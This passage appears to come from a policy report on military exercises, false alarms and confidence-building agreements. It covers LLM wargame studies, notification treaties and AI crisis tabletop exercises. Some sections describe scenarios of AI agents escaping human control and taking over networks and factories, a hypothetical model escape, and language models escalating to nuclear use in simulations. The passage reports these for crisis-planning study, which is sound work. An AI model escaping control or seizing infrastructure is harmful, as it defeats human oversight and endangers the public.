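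Several features of the simulation limit what it shows about perception. According to Payne's appendix, each side saw the other's signal only on the following turn, so a signal could build or ruin a reputation but came too late to warn of the move it accompanied. Some of the models' insight into their opponents also came from their instructions. Payne found it remarkable that GPT-5.2 described Gemini as erratic, dramatic and dangerously tolerant of risk, but the briefing for one of the two countries already described the rival leader in almost those words. The study also included only 21 games, and because the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

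At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's games, and no model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Only 9% of Schneider's human teams used nuclear weapons in their harsher scenario, but the two rates are hard to compare. Schneider's teams decided once, without an opponent, while Payne's models played for up to 40 turns under rules that gave territory to whichever side escalated further. Those rules gave a player who wanted to win little reason to concede. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) adds that the scenarios were extreme and that Payne did not use the companies' most capable models.

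Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that gave language models and national security experts the same US–China crisis. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to the scenario's wording and could not account for meaningful differences between opponents. This last failure is a serious defect in a tool for studying a particular adversary.

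AI players cannot stand in for real leaders, and some of the reasons will remain even as models improve. A leader in a nuclear crisis may be afraid for his family and his country, and Payne suggests that such fear helps sustain the taboo on using nuclear weapons. A model in a simulation has nothing comparable at stake. Real leaders also have to deal with generals who may disobey, rivals who want their jobs, and intelligence that may be wrong. A model playing China's president relies on what people have written about him, much of it by foreigners or for propaganda. The Americans who played the Soviet side in Proud Prophet had a similar limitation, because they worked from American experts' understanding of Soviet plans.

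The choice of AI model matters as much as the choice of division did at RAND. In the same alliance crisis, Claude and Gemini reached threats of all-out nuclear war within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 did not go beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. If a defence ministry used one of these models to play its enemy, its picture of that rival would depend heavily on which company's model it used.

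Models can still help in preparing a game, since they can play a scenario hundreds of times and show which details of the briefing change the result. Payne argues that their reasoning first has to be calibrated against human reasoning. Researchers could start with archived games, such as the Berlin game of 1961, by giving a model the opening moves and checking whether it predicts the rest. Success would show only that the model can predict how Americans play the Soviet side.

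## Notification, observers and other ways to prevent false alarms

Games can at best improve a government's guesses about a rival. Since 1975, many rival states have also agreed to share facts with each other by announcing exercises in advance, letting foreign officers watch them, or answering questions about unexpected troop movements. Diplomats call these steps confidence-building measures. The table lists the main agreements that cover exercises.

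| Agreement | What it covers | Notice | Who may watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki, 1975 | Manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops | 21 days | Observers, if the host invites them |
| Stockholm, 1986 | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 42 days | Observers from 17,000 troops, and inspectors on demand |
| US–Soviet, 1989 | One strategic exercise a year with heavy bombers | 14 days | Nobody |
| India–Pakistan, 1991 | Large exercises, with limits that vary by place | 15 to 60 days | Nobody |
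| Vienna Document, 2011 | 9,000 troops, or set numbers of tanks, other armoured vehicles or guns | 42 days | Observers from 13,000 troops, and inspectors on demand |
| Inter-Korean, 2018 | Bans on drills and flights near the border | None | Nobody |

### Helsinki and Stockholm

In a NATO paper, the allies identified "ambiguity about Soviet military activities" as a major source of instability in Europe. According to a history by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, governments feared that an army could use a large, regularly repeated exercise to launch a surprise attack.

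The 35 states that signed the CSCE's *Helsinki Final Act* in August 1975 promised to notify one another of their largest manoeuvres. Each notice had to include the purpose, area and approximate dates of the manoeuvre, and the type and number of troops. But inviting observers was voluntary, states could give less notice of manoeuvres they arranged at short notice, and the Soviet Union had to announce only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its European frontiers.

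Negotiators began work on stricter rules in Stockholm in January 1984, two months after Able Archer 83. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986), they spent most of the first eighteen months arguing about whether to adopt general declarations, as Moscow wanted, or specific measures, as NATO wanted. They could agree only after the Soviet Union indicated in late summer 1986 that it would accept inspections on its territory. The new rules applied as far east as the Ural Mountains.

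A Stockholm notice is much more detailed than a Helsinki one. The organiser has to list the tanks, artillery and divisions taking part, and give dates and map coordinates for each phase, from the first transfers to the recovery of the troops. Rivals can then compare the exercise with the plan. It is a warning sign if troops are still in the field after the recovery phase should have ended, as they were in Belarus in February 2022. States also have to announce exercises with more than 40,000 troops a year ahead, and those with more than 75,000 two years ahead.

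The OSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986) allows each signatory to send two observers to another signatory's exercise for as long as the number of troops is above the threshold. The host gives them a map and a briefing so that they can confirm that the exercise is "non-threatening in character", but it may keep them out of restricted sites.

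A state that has doubts about another's exercise can send inspectors without the invitation that observers need. The host can't refuse a request unless it has already accepted three inspections that year. It must admit the inspectors within 36 hours of the request, and they may stay for 48 hours. American officers carried out the first inspection in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

### The Vienna Document

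European states have since replaced the Stockholm rules with a series of Vienna Documents. The latest, the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011 on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2011), requires states to give notice of any exercise involving at least 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 other armoured combat vehicles or 250 large guns. Like its predecessors, it is politically but not legally binding, so a state that breaks it faces criticism but can't be taken to court.

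The document also lets a state ask another to explain unusual troop movements outside normal peacetime locations. The other state has 48 hours to reply. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the first state can call a meeting, which must take place within another 48 hours. This procedure can help where advance notice can't, because a worried government can use it immediately, even if nobody has called the activity an exercise.

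The European rules cover only activities in the field, so they would not have required notice of Able Archer 83, a command-post exercise.

### Agreements between nuclear rivals

The US–Soviet agreement of 1989 would not have covered Able Archer either. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises*, each side announces one exercise a year involving heavy bombers. The notice goes through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, two offices that the governments set up under a 1987 agreement to exchange such messages. Under a separate agreement, each side gives at least 24 hours' notice of any long-range ballistic missile launch, including the launch area and the expected landing area.

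These modest promises are easy to keep because a launch notice reveals little that a rival's radars and satellites would not. The notice also arrives before the launch, when it can still prevent alarm. The 1989 agreement has no expiry date, so it did not lapse when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in early 2026.

India and Pakistan signed their notification agreement in April 1991, after the two scares over Brasstacks and Kashmir. They give each other 15 days' notice of a division-level exercise, 30 days for a corps and 60 days for anything larger. The main force in a major exercise near the border must not point towards the other country, and the organiser must not build up supplies there. These two rules address the direction of the manoeuvres and the supplies behind them, which were the features of Brasstacks that mattered most.

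India has a similar arrangement with China. According to Outlook India's *Confidence Building Measures*, the two countries avoid exercises of more than a division, about 15,000 troops, close to their disputed border. They give 15 days' notice of any exercise there with more than about 5,000 troops. Local commanders pass on the notice at border meetings, so the officers most likely to see the troops hear about the exercise directly.

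Agreements of this kind leave gaps. In 2005, India and Pakistan agreed to announce ballistic missile tests, but the agreement did not cover air defence missiles, and Dawn reported that India tested two of these at about the same time. Governments may also disagree about whether the rules apply during a conflict. In 2025, during Operation Sindoor, India's military operation against Pakistan, a ruling-party member of parliament cited the 1991 agreement in a dispute over what India had told Pakistan. An opposition spokeswoman replied that the agreement was "meant for peacetime", according to the Lokmat Times.

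### The inter-Korean agreement

In September 2018 North and South Korea agreed to keep their forces apart rather than to notify each other of exercises. They banned artillery drills within 5 kilometres of the military demarcation line that divides the two countries, and restricted exercises at sea and flights near the border. They also agreed that troops must give a series of warnings before opening fire, which gives a crew that has strayed across the line time to turn back.

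The two sides suspended the agreement in stages in 2023 and 2024, as relations deteriorated again. In January 2026, Shin (2026) reported in *South Korea weighs restoring inter-Korean military pact* that there was broad support within the South Korean government for halting drills near the border again, but that the armed forces were more reluctant to restore the no-fly zones. The following month, the unification minister said the government would seek to restore the pact, including a no-fly zone. He had earlier expressed regret to the North over drones that South Korean civilians had flown across the border, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *South to seek to reinstate 2018 inter-Korean military pact* (2026).

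The military objects that the zones would also keep out its own reconnaissance drones. *Defense Ministry assures no gap in military readiness* (Jeong, 2026) explains that army divisions and corps resumed drone flights there after the South fully suspended the agreement in June 2024. Without those flights, the South might miss an attack. It might also become more nervous, because its commanders would have less evidence that the North's troops were doing nothing unusual. In February the military was still studying whether larger drones and satellites could fill the gap.

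### Staying below the thresholds

A state that wants to avoid observers can split an exercise. Under the Stockholm rules, troops count towards the same total only if they take part in one exercise "under a single operational command". Two exercises in the same week with separate commanders can therefore each stay below a threshold they would exceed together. Russia and Belarus declared about 12,700 troops for Zapad 2017, just below the 13,000 at which they would have had to invite observers. Western governments thought far more were taking part in related exercises.

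Thresholds also exempt activity that neighbours may find alarming. In October 2026 NATO's multinational brigade in Latvia began the largest exercise in its history. According to UA.News' *NATO has launched the large-scale military exercise "Resolute Reforger 2026" in Latvia* (2026), it involved about 3,000 troops, a third of the number that requires notice. At that size, it would have needed notice only if enough of its 1,000 pieces of equipment were tanks, armoured vehicles or guns. To narrow this gap, states agreed after 2011 that a state with no exercise large enough to require notice in a given year should announce one of its smaller ones.

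The exemption for snap exercises is a bigger weakness, because it applies however many troops take part. If the troops have had no warning, the organiser need only notify other states when the exercise starts, and must invite observers only if it lasts more than 72 hours. Governments had a legitimate reason for this exemption, since they can't test how fast a unit reacts if the date is announced in advance. But the government that orders a snap exercise knows about it beforehand, and other states can't easily check whether the troops did too.

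On 26 February 2014 Russia ordered a snap exercise with about 150,000 troops, and the next day armed men seized the parliament in Crimea. The exemption for snap exercises also makes a missing notice harder to interpret. In the earlier worked example, a missing notice was eight times as likely before an attack as before a routine exercise, because only 5% of routine exercises went unannounced. If states used the exemption for 40% of their routine exercises, the likelihood ratio would fall to 1, and a missing notice would no longer help distinguish an attack from a routine exercise.

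A simple reform would limit each state to a few snap exercises a year above a certain size and ban exercises that large near borders. Armies could still test how quickly they react, but they would have to run some tests with fewer troops or farther from where they expect to fight.

### Ukraine's requests for an explanation

States used the inspection rules heavily after Russia seized Crimea. By October 2014, according to the Wikipedia article *Vienna Document*, 27 states had taken part in 19 verification visits to Ukraine, and 11 states, including Ukraine, had taken part in 5 visits to Russia. Ukraine could use these visits to show that it was hiding nothing, but Russia, whose intentions worried the other states more, received fewer.

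In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia to explain the troops around Ukraine's borders. Russia did not answer within the 48-hour deadline. Ukraine also asked Belarus about the exercise Allied Resolve, and Belarus replied that it was below the threshold for notice. Estonian intelligence put the Russian force sent to Belarus at about 20,000, more than twice that threshold. Belarus's reply may still have been technically correct if the organisers had divided the troops among several exercises.

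The procedure did not stop the invasion, but Russia's silence gave other governments some evidence that it was planning an attack, because a country that only wanted to train would have lost little by showing the plan and admitting inspectors. The silence did not prove it, since a government may also refuse to answer out of pride or to keep its rivals guessing. Ukraine had made a similar request in April 2021, during an earlier Russian build-up that did not lead to an invasion.

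### Zapad 2025 and the position in 2026

Zapad 2025, a Russian–Belarusian exercise in September 2025, was less secretive than its predecessors in some ways. Belarus had said months earlier that it would halve the number of troops on its territory and move the main manoeuvres away from its western border. It also invited foreign officers, and two Americans were among those who watched at a training ground near Borisov on 15 September. But Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, said the next day that 100,000 troops were taking part in the exercise as a whole, most of them outside Belarus.

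The visit had some value because Belarus would have had reason to avoid it if troops near Borisov were about to attack. It provided less evidence about troops elsewhere, whom the guests did not see. A host reveals much less when it chooses the day and the training ground than when it has to admit inspectors at 36 hours' notice to an area they choose.

The prospects for new European rules are poor. In June 2026 the OSCE's secretary general, Feridun Sinirlioğlu, proposed updating instruments such as the Vienna Document. According to Vindobona's *OSCE Security Conference in Vienna Seeks New Approaches to Arms Control* (2026), he wants states to limit ambiguous and coercive behaviour as well as troop numbers, and to share a current picture of military activity instead of fixed exchanges of old data. This would help with split exercises, because several small ones would show up together. Governments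 would also have to reveal much more about where their forces are each day.

Russia has rejected an independent role for the OSCE in any future agreement on conventional forces. In Sputnik's *Russia Questions Whether OSCE Should Be Involved in Arms Control* (2026), published on 6 December, the Russian envoy Yulia Zhdanova blames this position on the record of the OSCE's monitoring mission in Ukraine. Russia might accept inspections by the states themselves, as under the existing documents, but she does not offer any.

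Russian officials describe European exercises as preparation for war. Vedomosti's *Полянский* (2026) quotes Dmitry Polyansky, Russia's envoy to the OSCE, who listed exercises from Italy to Finland and a plan to use an exercise in Poland to rehearse moving troops to Ukraine. This may be propaganda, but the plan to send European troops to Ukraine is real. Although notice can correct a false belief about what troops are doing, better notice of this exercise would not remove Russia's objection to it, because the two sides' interests conflict.

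### Choosing when and where to exercise

Organisers can lower the risk of a false alarm without the other side's agreement, though each way of doing so costs them something.

An exercise is easier to misread during a crisis, when the observer already thinks an attack fairly likely. Postponing it to a quieter month avoids adding to the alarm but weakens deterrence, because a crisis is also when allies most want to see that help would come. If a government routinely postpones its exercises during crises, a rival will also find it more alarming when one goes ahead. A fixed calendar avoids this problem, but some exercises will then fall during crises.

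In August 2026 President Trump ordered cuts to American exercises with South Korea, which he said sent a "totally inappropriate and hostile" signal to the North. The allies then ended the Ulchi Freedom Shield exercise early, according to The Korea Times' *Lee respects Trump's decision to promote dialogue with NK* (2026). Some observers thought he was really punishing Seoul for its reluctance to help in the war with Iran. An exercise cut short for unclear reasons may reassure a rival less than one planned as a small exercise, because the rival can't tell whether the next one will be small too.

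Holding exercises far from the border can also prevent false alarms, because it keeps the troops out of position to attack. They would have to move closer first, and the rival would probably see them. In May 2026 Mikhail Ulyanov, a Russian envoy in Vienna, cited artillery drills in Finland, 70 kilometres from the Russian border, as a sign that European NATO members were obsessed with war, according to Lenta.ru's *Европейских участников НАТО назвали одержимыми идеей войны* (2026).

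Exercising away from the border is less realistic, and troops who would have to defend a border learn less if they never practise there. The loss is greatest for small countries. Latvia has little territory that is far from Russia or Belarus, and South Korean gunners on islands near the North can't practise defending those islands anywhere else. Such countries could instead limit what they bring to the border, for instance by leaving bridging equipment and large stocks of ammunition behind.

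### Procedures, leaders and messages

A rival who knows an exercise well may still be alarmed when part of it changes, as the new message formats in Able Archer 83 showed. Armies can't stop changing their procedures just because a rival is used to the old ones, but organisers can change one thing at a time or tell the rival in advance that a change is coming. They can do this without revealing what new messages mean, though drawing attention to the messages gives up some secrecy. It is safer to try a new procedure first in a wargame or tabletop exercise, which produces no radio traffic for a rival to intercept.

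Leaving national leaders out of a nuclear exercise, as the White House did in 1983, removes one of the signs that rivals watch for. But a president may then face these decisions for the first time in a real crisis. Leaders can still practise without changing their public schedules, either through stand-ins, as in Proud Prophet, or in a tabletop exercise during an ordinary working day.

Marking every exercise message as such and sending it over a separate network mainly helps keep the organiser's own staff from mistaking an exercise for a real attack, as happened at NORAD in 1979 and in Hawaii in 2018. Separate networks are expensive, and staff who train on them get less practice with the equipment they would use in war. Organisers can make up for some of this by copying the live system's layout and software without connecting the two. A rival who intercepts the marked messages may also be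 partly reassured, but an attacker could mark real orders as an exercise.

### Stopping an exercise and going home

An exercise also needs a signal that stops it. British and Canadian troops say "no duff" on the radio to show that a message is about a real event, such as an injury, and not the scenario. A signal like this would settle the question put to the air traffic controller in Boston on 11 September 2001, which was whether the hijacking was real or part of an exercise. Staff should have to confirm any call to stop by a second route, because a false stop wastes training time and an intruder on the network could use one to paralyse a headquarters.

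Rival governments could go further and agree on a signal that either could use to ask for a pause in the other's exercise if something looked wrong. The European and US–Soviet agreements let states ask questions, but not halt an exercise. A hostile government could use the signal just to interrupt its rival's training. Allowing each side one short pause a year would limit the disruption and give governments a reason to save the pause for when they were really worried.

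To ask for a pause or an explanation, a government needs someone to call. The contact is of little use if neither side trusts it, as with the Indian–Pakistani hotline during Brasstacks. Lines that carry routine messages, like those between the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, give staff regular practice and let each side build up a record of whether the other's messages turn out to be true. The main drawback is a loss of secrecy, because asking about a particular unit reveals that the caller has been watching it.

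Korea shows how the lack of a working contact can make an incident harder to interpret. In September 2026 President Lee Jae Myung said that dialogue with the North had ceased, according to The Korea Times' *Lee reaffirms commitment to establishing peace regime on Korean Peninsula* (2026). Three days later, an explosion in the demilitarised zone injured three South Korean service members. Seoul blamed North Korean mines, according to Yi's *President keeps NK dialogue push amid DMZ mine dispute* (2026). With no dialogue, the South had little chance to ask the North what had happened or to judge its answer. The allies had scaled back their exercises a month earlier, which may have lowered tension but did not help the South find out what had caused the explosion.

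Finally, troops should go home when the organiser said they would, so that the exercise does not leave behind a force that could attack later. The agreement that ended the 1987 crisis between India and Pakistan set a deadline for the first withdrawals and, according to the Los Angeles Times, also lowered the readiness of both navies. A quick withdrawal weakens deterrence somewhat, and allies near the border may have wanted the troops to stay. Other states must also be able to verify the withdrawal. On 15 February 2022 Russia announced that some of its troops near Ukraine were returning to base, but NATO saw no sign of a real withdrawal, and the invasion began nine days later.

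A government that can adopt only some of these measures would do well to start with separate networks, a clear stop signal and a regularly used contact. These cost money and reduce secrecy somewhat, but they do little to weaken deterrence. Moving an exercise away from a border or rescheduling it to avoid a crisis may reassure a rival more, but it also sacrifices part of the purpose of many exercises.

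### Can an attacker follow the rules?

Egypt announced the dates of its exercise before attacking Israel in 1973, and Russia and Belarus announced the dates of theirs before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Critics can therefore argue that advance notice helps attackers pass off their preparations as training.

Inspection is a better safeguard than notice, as in the worked example, because an attacker would have to hide ammunition, field hospitals and bridging equipment from foreign officers, or delay the attack until they left. Notice still helps, because inspectors learn from it where to go and can compare the announced plan with what they find.

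But inspectors can miss things too, because a two-day visit is short and the host can keep them out of restricted sites. They may also learn little by talking to officers, since most Egyptian officers did not know they were about to attack. A state can also let inspectors see a genuine exercise, then decide whether to attack after they leave.

More information would not have been enough in 1973, because Israeli lookouts could already see most of what inspectors would have reported. Inspection helps most when governments lack facts, as India's and Pakistan's did in 1990, and less when they have the facts and are sure how to interpret them.

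### How little is known about results

The visits that American attachés made in India and Pakistan that year are among the best evidence that outside observers can calm a crisis, because both governments were worried beforehand and reportedly felt reassured afterwards. Few other cases allow a before-and-after comparison. States have given many notices and hosted many visits under the European agreements, but this record of compliance doesn't show whether anyone would have misread an exercise without them.

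No state is known to have started a war in Europe after 1986 because it mistook an announced exercise for an attack, but this is weak evidence that notification agreements work. The Cold War was ending, armies were shrinking, and large exercises were becoming rarer, so false alarms would probably have declined anyway. Governments also tend to sign these agreements when relations are improving and abandon them when relations get worse, so simply comparing years with and without an agreement would overstate its effect.

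Researchers could learn more from observer visits. Before each visit, a government could record how likely it thought an attack was and which facts would change its mind, then record a new estimate when its observers returned. After some years it could check whether the visits had made its estimates more accurate or only lower. The government would not need its rival's cooperation, and it could keep the records secret until they were no longer sensitive.

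## Tabletop exercises with governments and AI developers

The agreements on notice and observers cover troops, aircraft and missiles, but not the exercises that governments and research institutes have held since 2024 to prepare for crises involving AI. Nearly all of these are tabletop exercises that last a few hours. AI developers have joined some of them, but in others officials and researchers discuss what developers should do without any developers present.

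### The first American exercise with companies

In June 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect American networks, held the US government's first tabletop exercise with companies on an AI security incident. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* reported that more than 50 people, including staff from Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir, met for four hours at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* describes the scenario only as a cybersecurity incident involving a system that uses AI. CISA did not publish the details, and organisers of such exercises usually don't.

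Clayton Romans of CISA told Axios that the exercise helped the agency work out whom to call at the companies after an AI incident, and helped the companies work out whom to call in government.

In a blog post, *Thoughts*, one participant doubted that a lack of contacts was the main problem and suggested that companies may withhold information because sharing it seems riskier than keeping it. A large group may include a company's customers, suppliers and competitors, and a company may see the Justice Department differently from the Pentagon. If the government suspected a foreign attack, it might need a company's records within hours, and the company might not hand them over even if officials knew whom to call.

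### RAND's exercises with an unidentified attacker

The largest series comes from RAND, which has run hundreds of "Day After" sessions, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that could match people at nearly all intellectual work. Typically, 10 to 16 players spend two hours acting as the US president's senior national security advisers. They respond to a crisis in the first turn and to a new development in the second. RAND often calls these sessions games, although the adversary follows a script.

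*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a tabletop exercise, starting in spring 2025. In the first turn, an unidentified attacker has hijacked vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible. The agents are spreading through networks worldwide and taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

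In every run, players tried to work out who was behind the attack, because the best responses to different attackers were incompatible.

| Suspected attacker | Response players favoured | China's role in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Useful member |
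| AI agents outside human control | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents spreading | Close partner |

A government that mobilised against China in the first turn would have raised a false alarm and, a week later, needed urgent help from the country it had just threatened. Players therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. They also wanted a way to tell quickly whether an AI agent had attacked by accident or on someone's orders.

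All four groups thought it would help to set up a back channel with China before any crisis to discuss out-of-control AI. They also wanted better ways to coordinate with the companies that build and operate AI systems and robots. But the players came from government, RAND and other research organisations, so no developer was there to explain whom to call or what it would be willing to share.

RAND's Cyber Surprise scenario never settles who the attacker is. The scenario begins when US intelligence learns that China has an AI system that finds and repairs software flaws, according to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about six sessions held in 2025. American spies start to lose their long-standing access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit American banks, manufacturers and telecommunications, and cripple systems in Taiwan as a typhoon approaches. The evidence points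 to China, but an AI that has escaped its operators or a third party could also be responsible.

Many players nevertheless wanted to sabotage the Chinese system, or to use their remaining access before it disappeared. Like Schelling's vulnerable missiles, access that would soon be lost tempted them to act before they had the evidence. The scenario also illustrates the security dilemma. Repairing one's own software is almost purely defensive, yet it alarmed the players because it removed an American advantage.

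In other scenarios, the uncertainty concerns what an AI system can do. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year. An American company then says it has already reached AGI and asks for government support. Players had to judge whether either technical claim was true. How seriously they considered steps that could destabilise relations with China depended on how large an advantage they expected the first country to build AGI to gain.

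*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 participants, including senior officials and technical experts. In the scenario, the accidental release of a virus designed with AI causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. Players debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them, and what should count as grounds for escalation. Their top priority was better disease surveillance and early warning. Early detection might also help show where an outbreak began, which matters when a laboratory accident could look like an attack.

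RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games in which the script has China stir up American anger about AI and then escalate to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players were slow to identify China as the attacker and struggled to tell genuine protest from foreign influence in time to respond. The researchers recommend forming partnerships with AI developers before a crisis.

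China is a suspect or a rival in most of these scenarios, so an official who played several of them could become more likely to blame China for an ambiguous incident. Robot Insurgency is a useful corrective because the obvious suspect turns out to be innocent.

### Exercises in Europe and Canada

RAND Europe ran three exercises with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mila, a Canadian research institute. The exercises took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing members of a cabinet (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). In the first turn, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer the government has funded, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. In the second, a competitor releases an equally capable model that has few safeguards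 and that anyone can download, so pressuring the first developer no longer solves the problem.

The officials could not reliably assess FlowGPT themselves and depended on what its developer chose to tell them. They also debated whether to share intelligence about the threat only with close allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries. A government in their position would struggle to reassure a worried neighbour, because it could only repeat the company's account.

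Other exercises have been more exploratory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes one held in Washington that April. Participants playing US agencies or China received ambiguous intelligence that an AI developer might have lost control of a model, and then signs of foreign interference. That spring the Canadian government's Privy Council Office and CIGI, a Canadian think tank, held a full-day exercise on possible futures for AI. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* calls its findings preliminary.

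### Developers' private exercises

AI developers also rehearse crises without governments. In October 2026 Ya Libnan republished an Axios report that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for the public and political backlash after an AI disaster. They thought the most likely disaster was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI confirmed its teams work through a range of scenarios in "preparedness exercises" and said it does not regard the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

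According to Axios, the planning mainly aims to educate members of Congress, who would be under pressure to pass new laws. Axios mentions no preparations for explaining a disaster to a foreign government. Some security specialists consider the worst cases unlikely. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* quotes Greg Notch of the security company Expel, who called a warning that AI agents could take over the internet "far-fetched".

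### What the after-action reports cannot show

Most players come from one side. Current or former American officials filled 17 of the 50 player places in the four Robot Insurgency runs, and analysts from RAND and other research organisations filled the other 33. RAND has included players from Asia in games on the economic effects of AI, according to its *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*. But the exercises about attacks did little to test players' beliefs about how Beijing would react.

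The findings are also impressions, based on themes that researchers identify in notes of the players' discussions. This is a reasonable way to find gaps in a plan, and Rich Girven of RAND describes the aim of the series as preparedness, not prediction. But players do not have to pay for the capabilities they request, so they have little reason to limit their requests. The reports also do not show that a back channel or a faster way to identify an attacker would have led to better decisions.

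Smith and colleagues suggest that players in future runs might be able to identify the attacker quickly. If RAND gave this ability to some groups at random, it could see how much the ability changed their decisions. RAND could also record how many players suspected China in the first turn to get a rough rate of false accusations.

### What a rival could observe

A rival state might notice several signs of an exercise between a government and an AI developer.

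- **Official visits.** These are now routine. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reported in May 2026 that the US government's main centre for testing AI models had completed more than 40 evaluations. The Pentagon had also agreed with seven companies to use their AI on classified networks. One more visit is weak evidence of anything unusual.
- **Staff recalls.** A developer may cancel leave or call engineers in overnight for an exercise, but also for an outage, a product launch or a real emergency.
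- **Network isolation.** Disconnecting a data centre is expensive, and customers may notice at once. Companies rarely do it without a serious reason, so it is the most alarming sign on this list.
- **Published scenarios.** RAND published the Robot Insurgency report in October 2025, about half a year after the first run. A Chinese analyst can read such reports and learn that former senior officials discussed sabotaging Chinese AI. The analyst might then mistake what players said in a two-hour session for American policy.

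Second-hand accounts can mislead a rival too. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Mythos, an Anthropic model, "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. A US official later said in Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) that the model had found some vulnerabilities within hours during a test with US intelligence agencies, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. A foreign government that heard only the senator would have overestimated what the model could do to the government's own networks.

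### A hypothetical takeover drill

In a hypothetical case, the US government and an AI developer rehearse an emergency in which officials take control of the company because one of its models may have escaped. To make the drill realistic, they act it out rather than only discuss it. On a Friday evening, Pentagon and intelligence officials arrive at the company's headquarters. The company recalls its engineers and disconnects a large data centre. Customers in Europe and Asia lose service, and the company mentions only maintenance on its website.

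Chinese intelligence has been watching for signs that Washington will seize a leading developer and turn its best model against China. It estimates a 1% chance of this in any given month. It would expect to see a cut-off like this in 90% of months with a real takeover, and in 3% of other months because of drills. The cut-off is therefore 30 times as likely in a month with a real takeover, which raises the estimated chance of one to about 23%. The visit and the recall barely change that estimate, because a drill would involve them too.

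China might then think it has to act. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a game. In the simplest version, sabotage is each side's best choice whatever the other does, even though both would gain more by cooperating. Chinese officials might also reason as the players in Cyber Surprise did, and decide to use their access to the company before a takeover ended it. On Saturday morning their hackers break into the company's office network, which is still connected.

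Some staff who find the intruders lose hours because they assume the intrusion is part of the drill. Once it is clear that the intrusion is real, American officials conclude that China waited until the company was distracted. Few suspect that their exercise prompted the attack, because they know the exercise was harmless. Each government now has real evidence that the other is hostile.

The company could have avoided most of this by practising on a copy of its network. If it had to disconnect the real one, it could have announced a test in advance and said when service would return. Suppose 95% of drills but only 10% of real takeovers would be announced this way and end on time. When service returned as promised, China's estimate of the probability of a real takeover would fall from 23% to about 3%. China would be reassured only at the end, which is a good reason to keep the drill short.

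No published account of an exercise involving governments and AI developers describes a rival misreading it. The exercises took place around a table, and the accounts don't mention live networks going down, so a rival had little to misread. However, a rival could have misread one without the organisers knowing. American analysts were slow to notice the Soviet reaction to Able Archer 83, and suspicion about a company might leave even fewer traces.

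### How companies differ from armies

A real restriction in June 2026 gave foreign observers some idea of what a takeover or shutdown might look like. The Trump administration ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic complied by disabling the models for all customers, but said that the potential security issue behind the order did not justify it. The reasons for the order were unclear even to close observers in the United States. In *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*, Transformer could not tell whether the White House was reacting to reports that Anthropic had expanded access to Mythos without permission. A foreign government had even less information, and might have suspected that the United States was keeping the models for itself.

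Anthropic's public disagreement would be unusual in a military exercise, where officers are expected to support their government's account. An AI developer may speak before its government does, or contradict it, leaving a rival to decide whom to believe. But a company's independence can also make a reassuring statement more credible, because a government that wanted to pass off a real takeover as a drill would need the company to lie for it.

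Companies also have no duties under agreements such as the Vienna Document, which counts troops and weapons. A government could promise to give notice of companies' exercises, but it may not know about the private ones. A rival with a question would probably have to ask the government, which might depend on the company for the answer, as the officials in RAND Europe's exercises did.

Finally, AI developers have customers abroad. An army can usually close a training area without affecting anyone in another country, but a developer that disconnects a data centre may interrupt the work of foreign businesses and government offices. A cut-off is therefore hard to hide, and other governments have a direct interest in it. Developers can also give notice of a planned test simply by telling customers, as they would about maintenance.

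### The 2023 proposal for shared exercises

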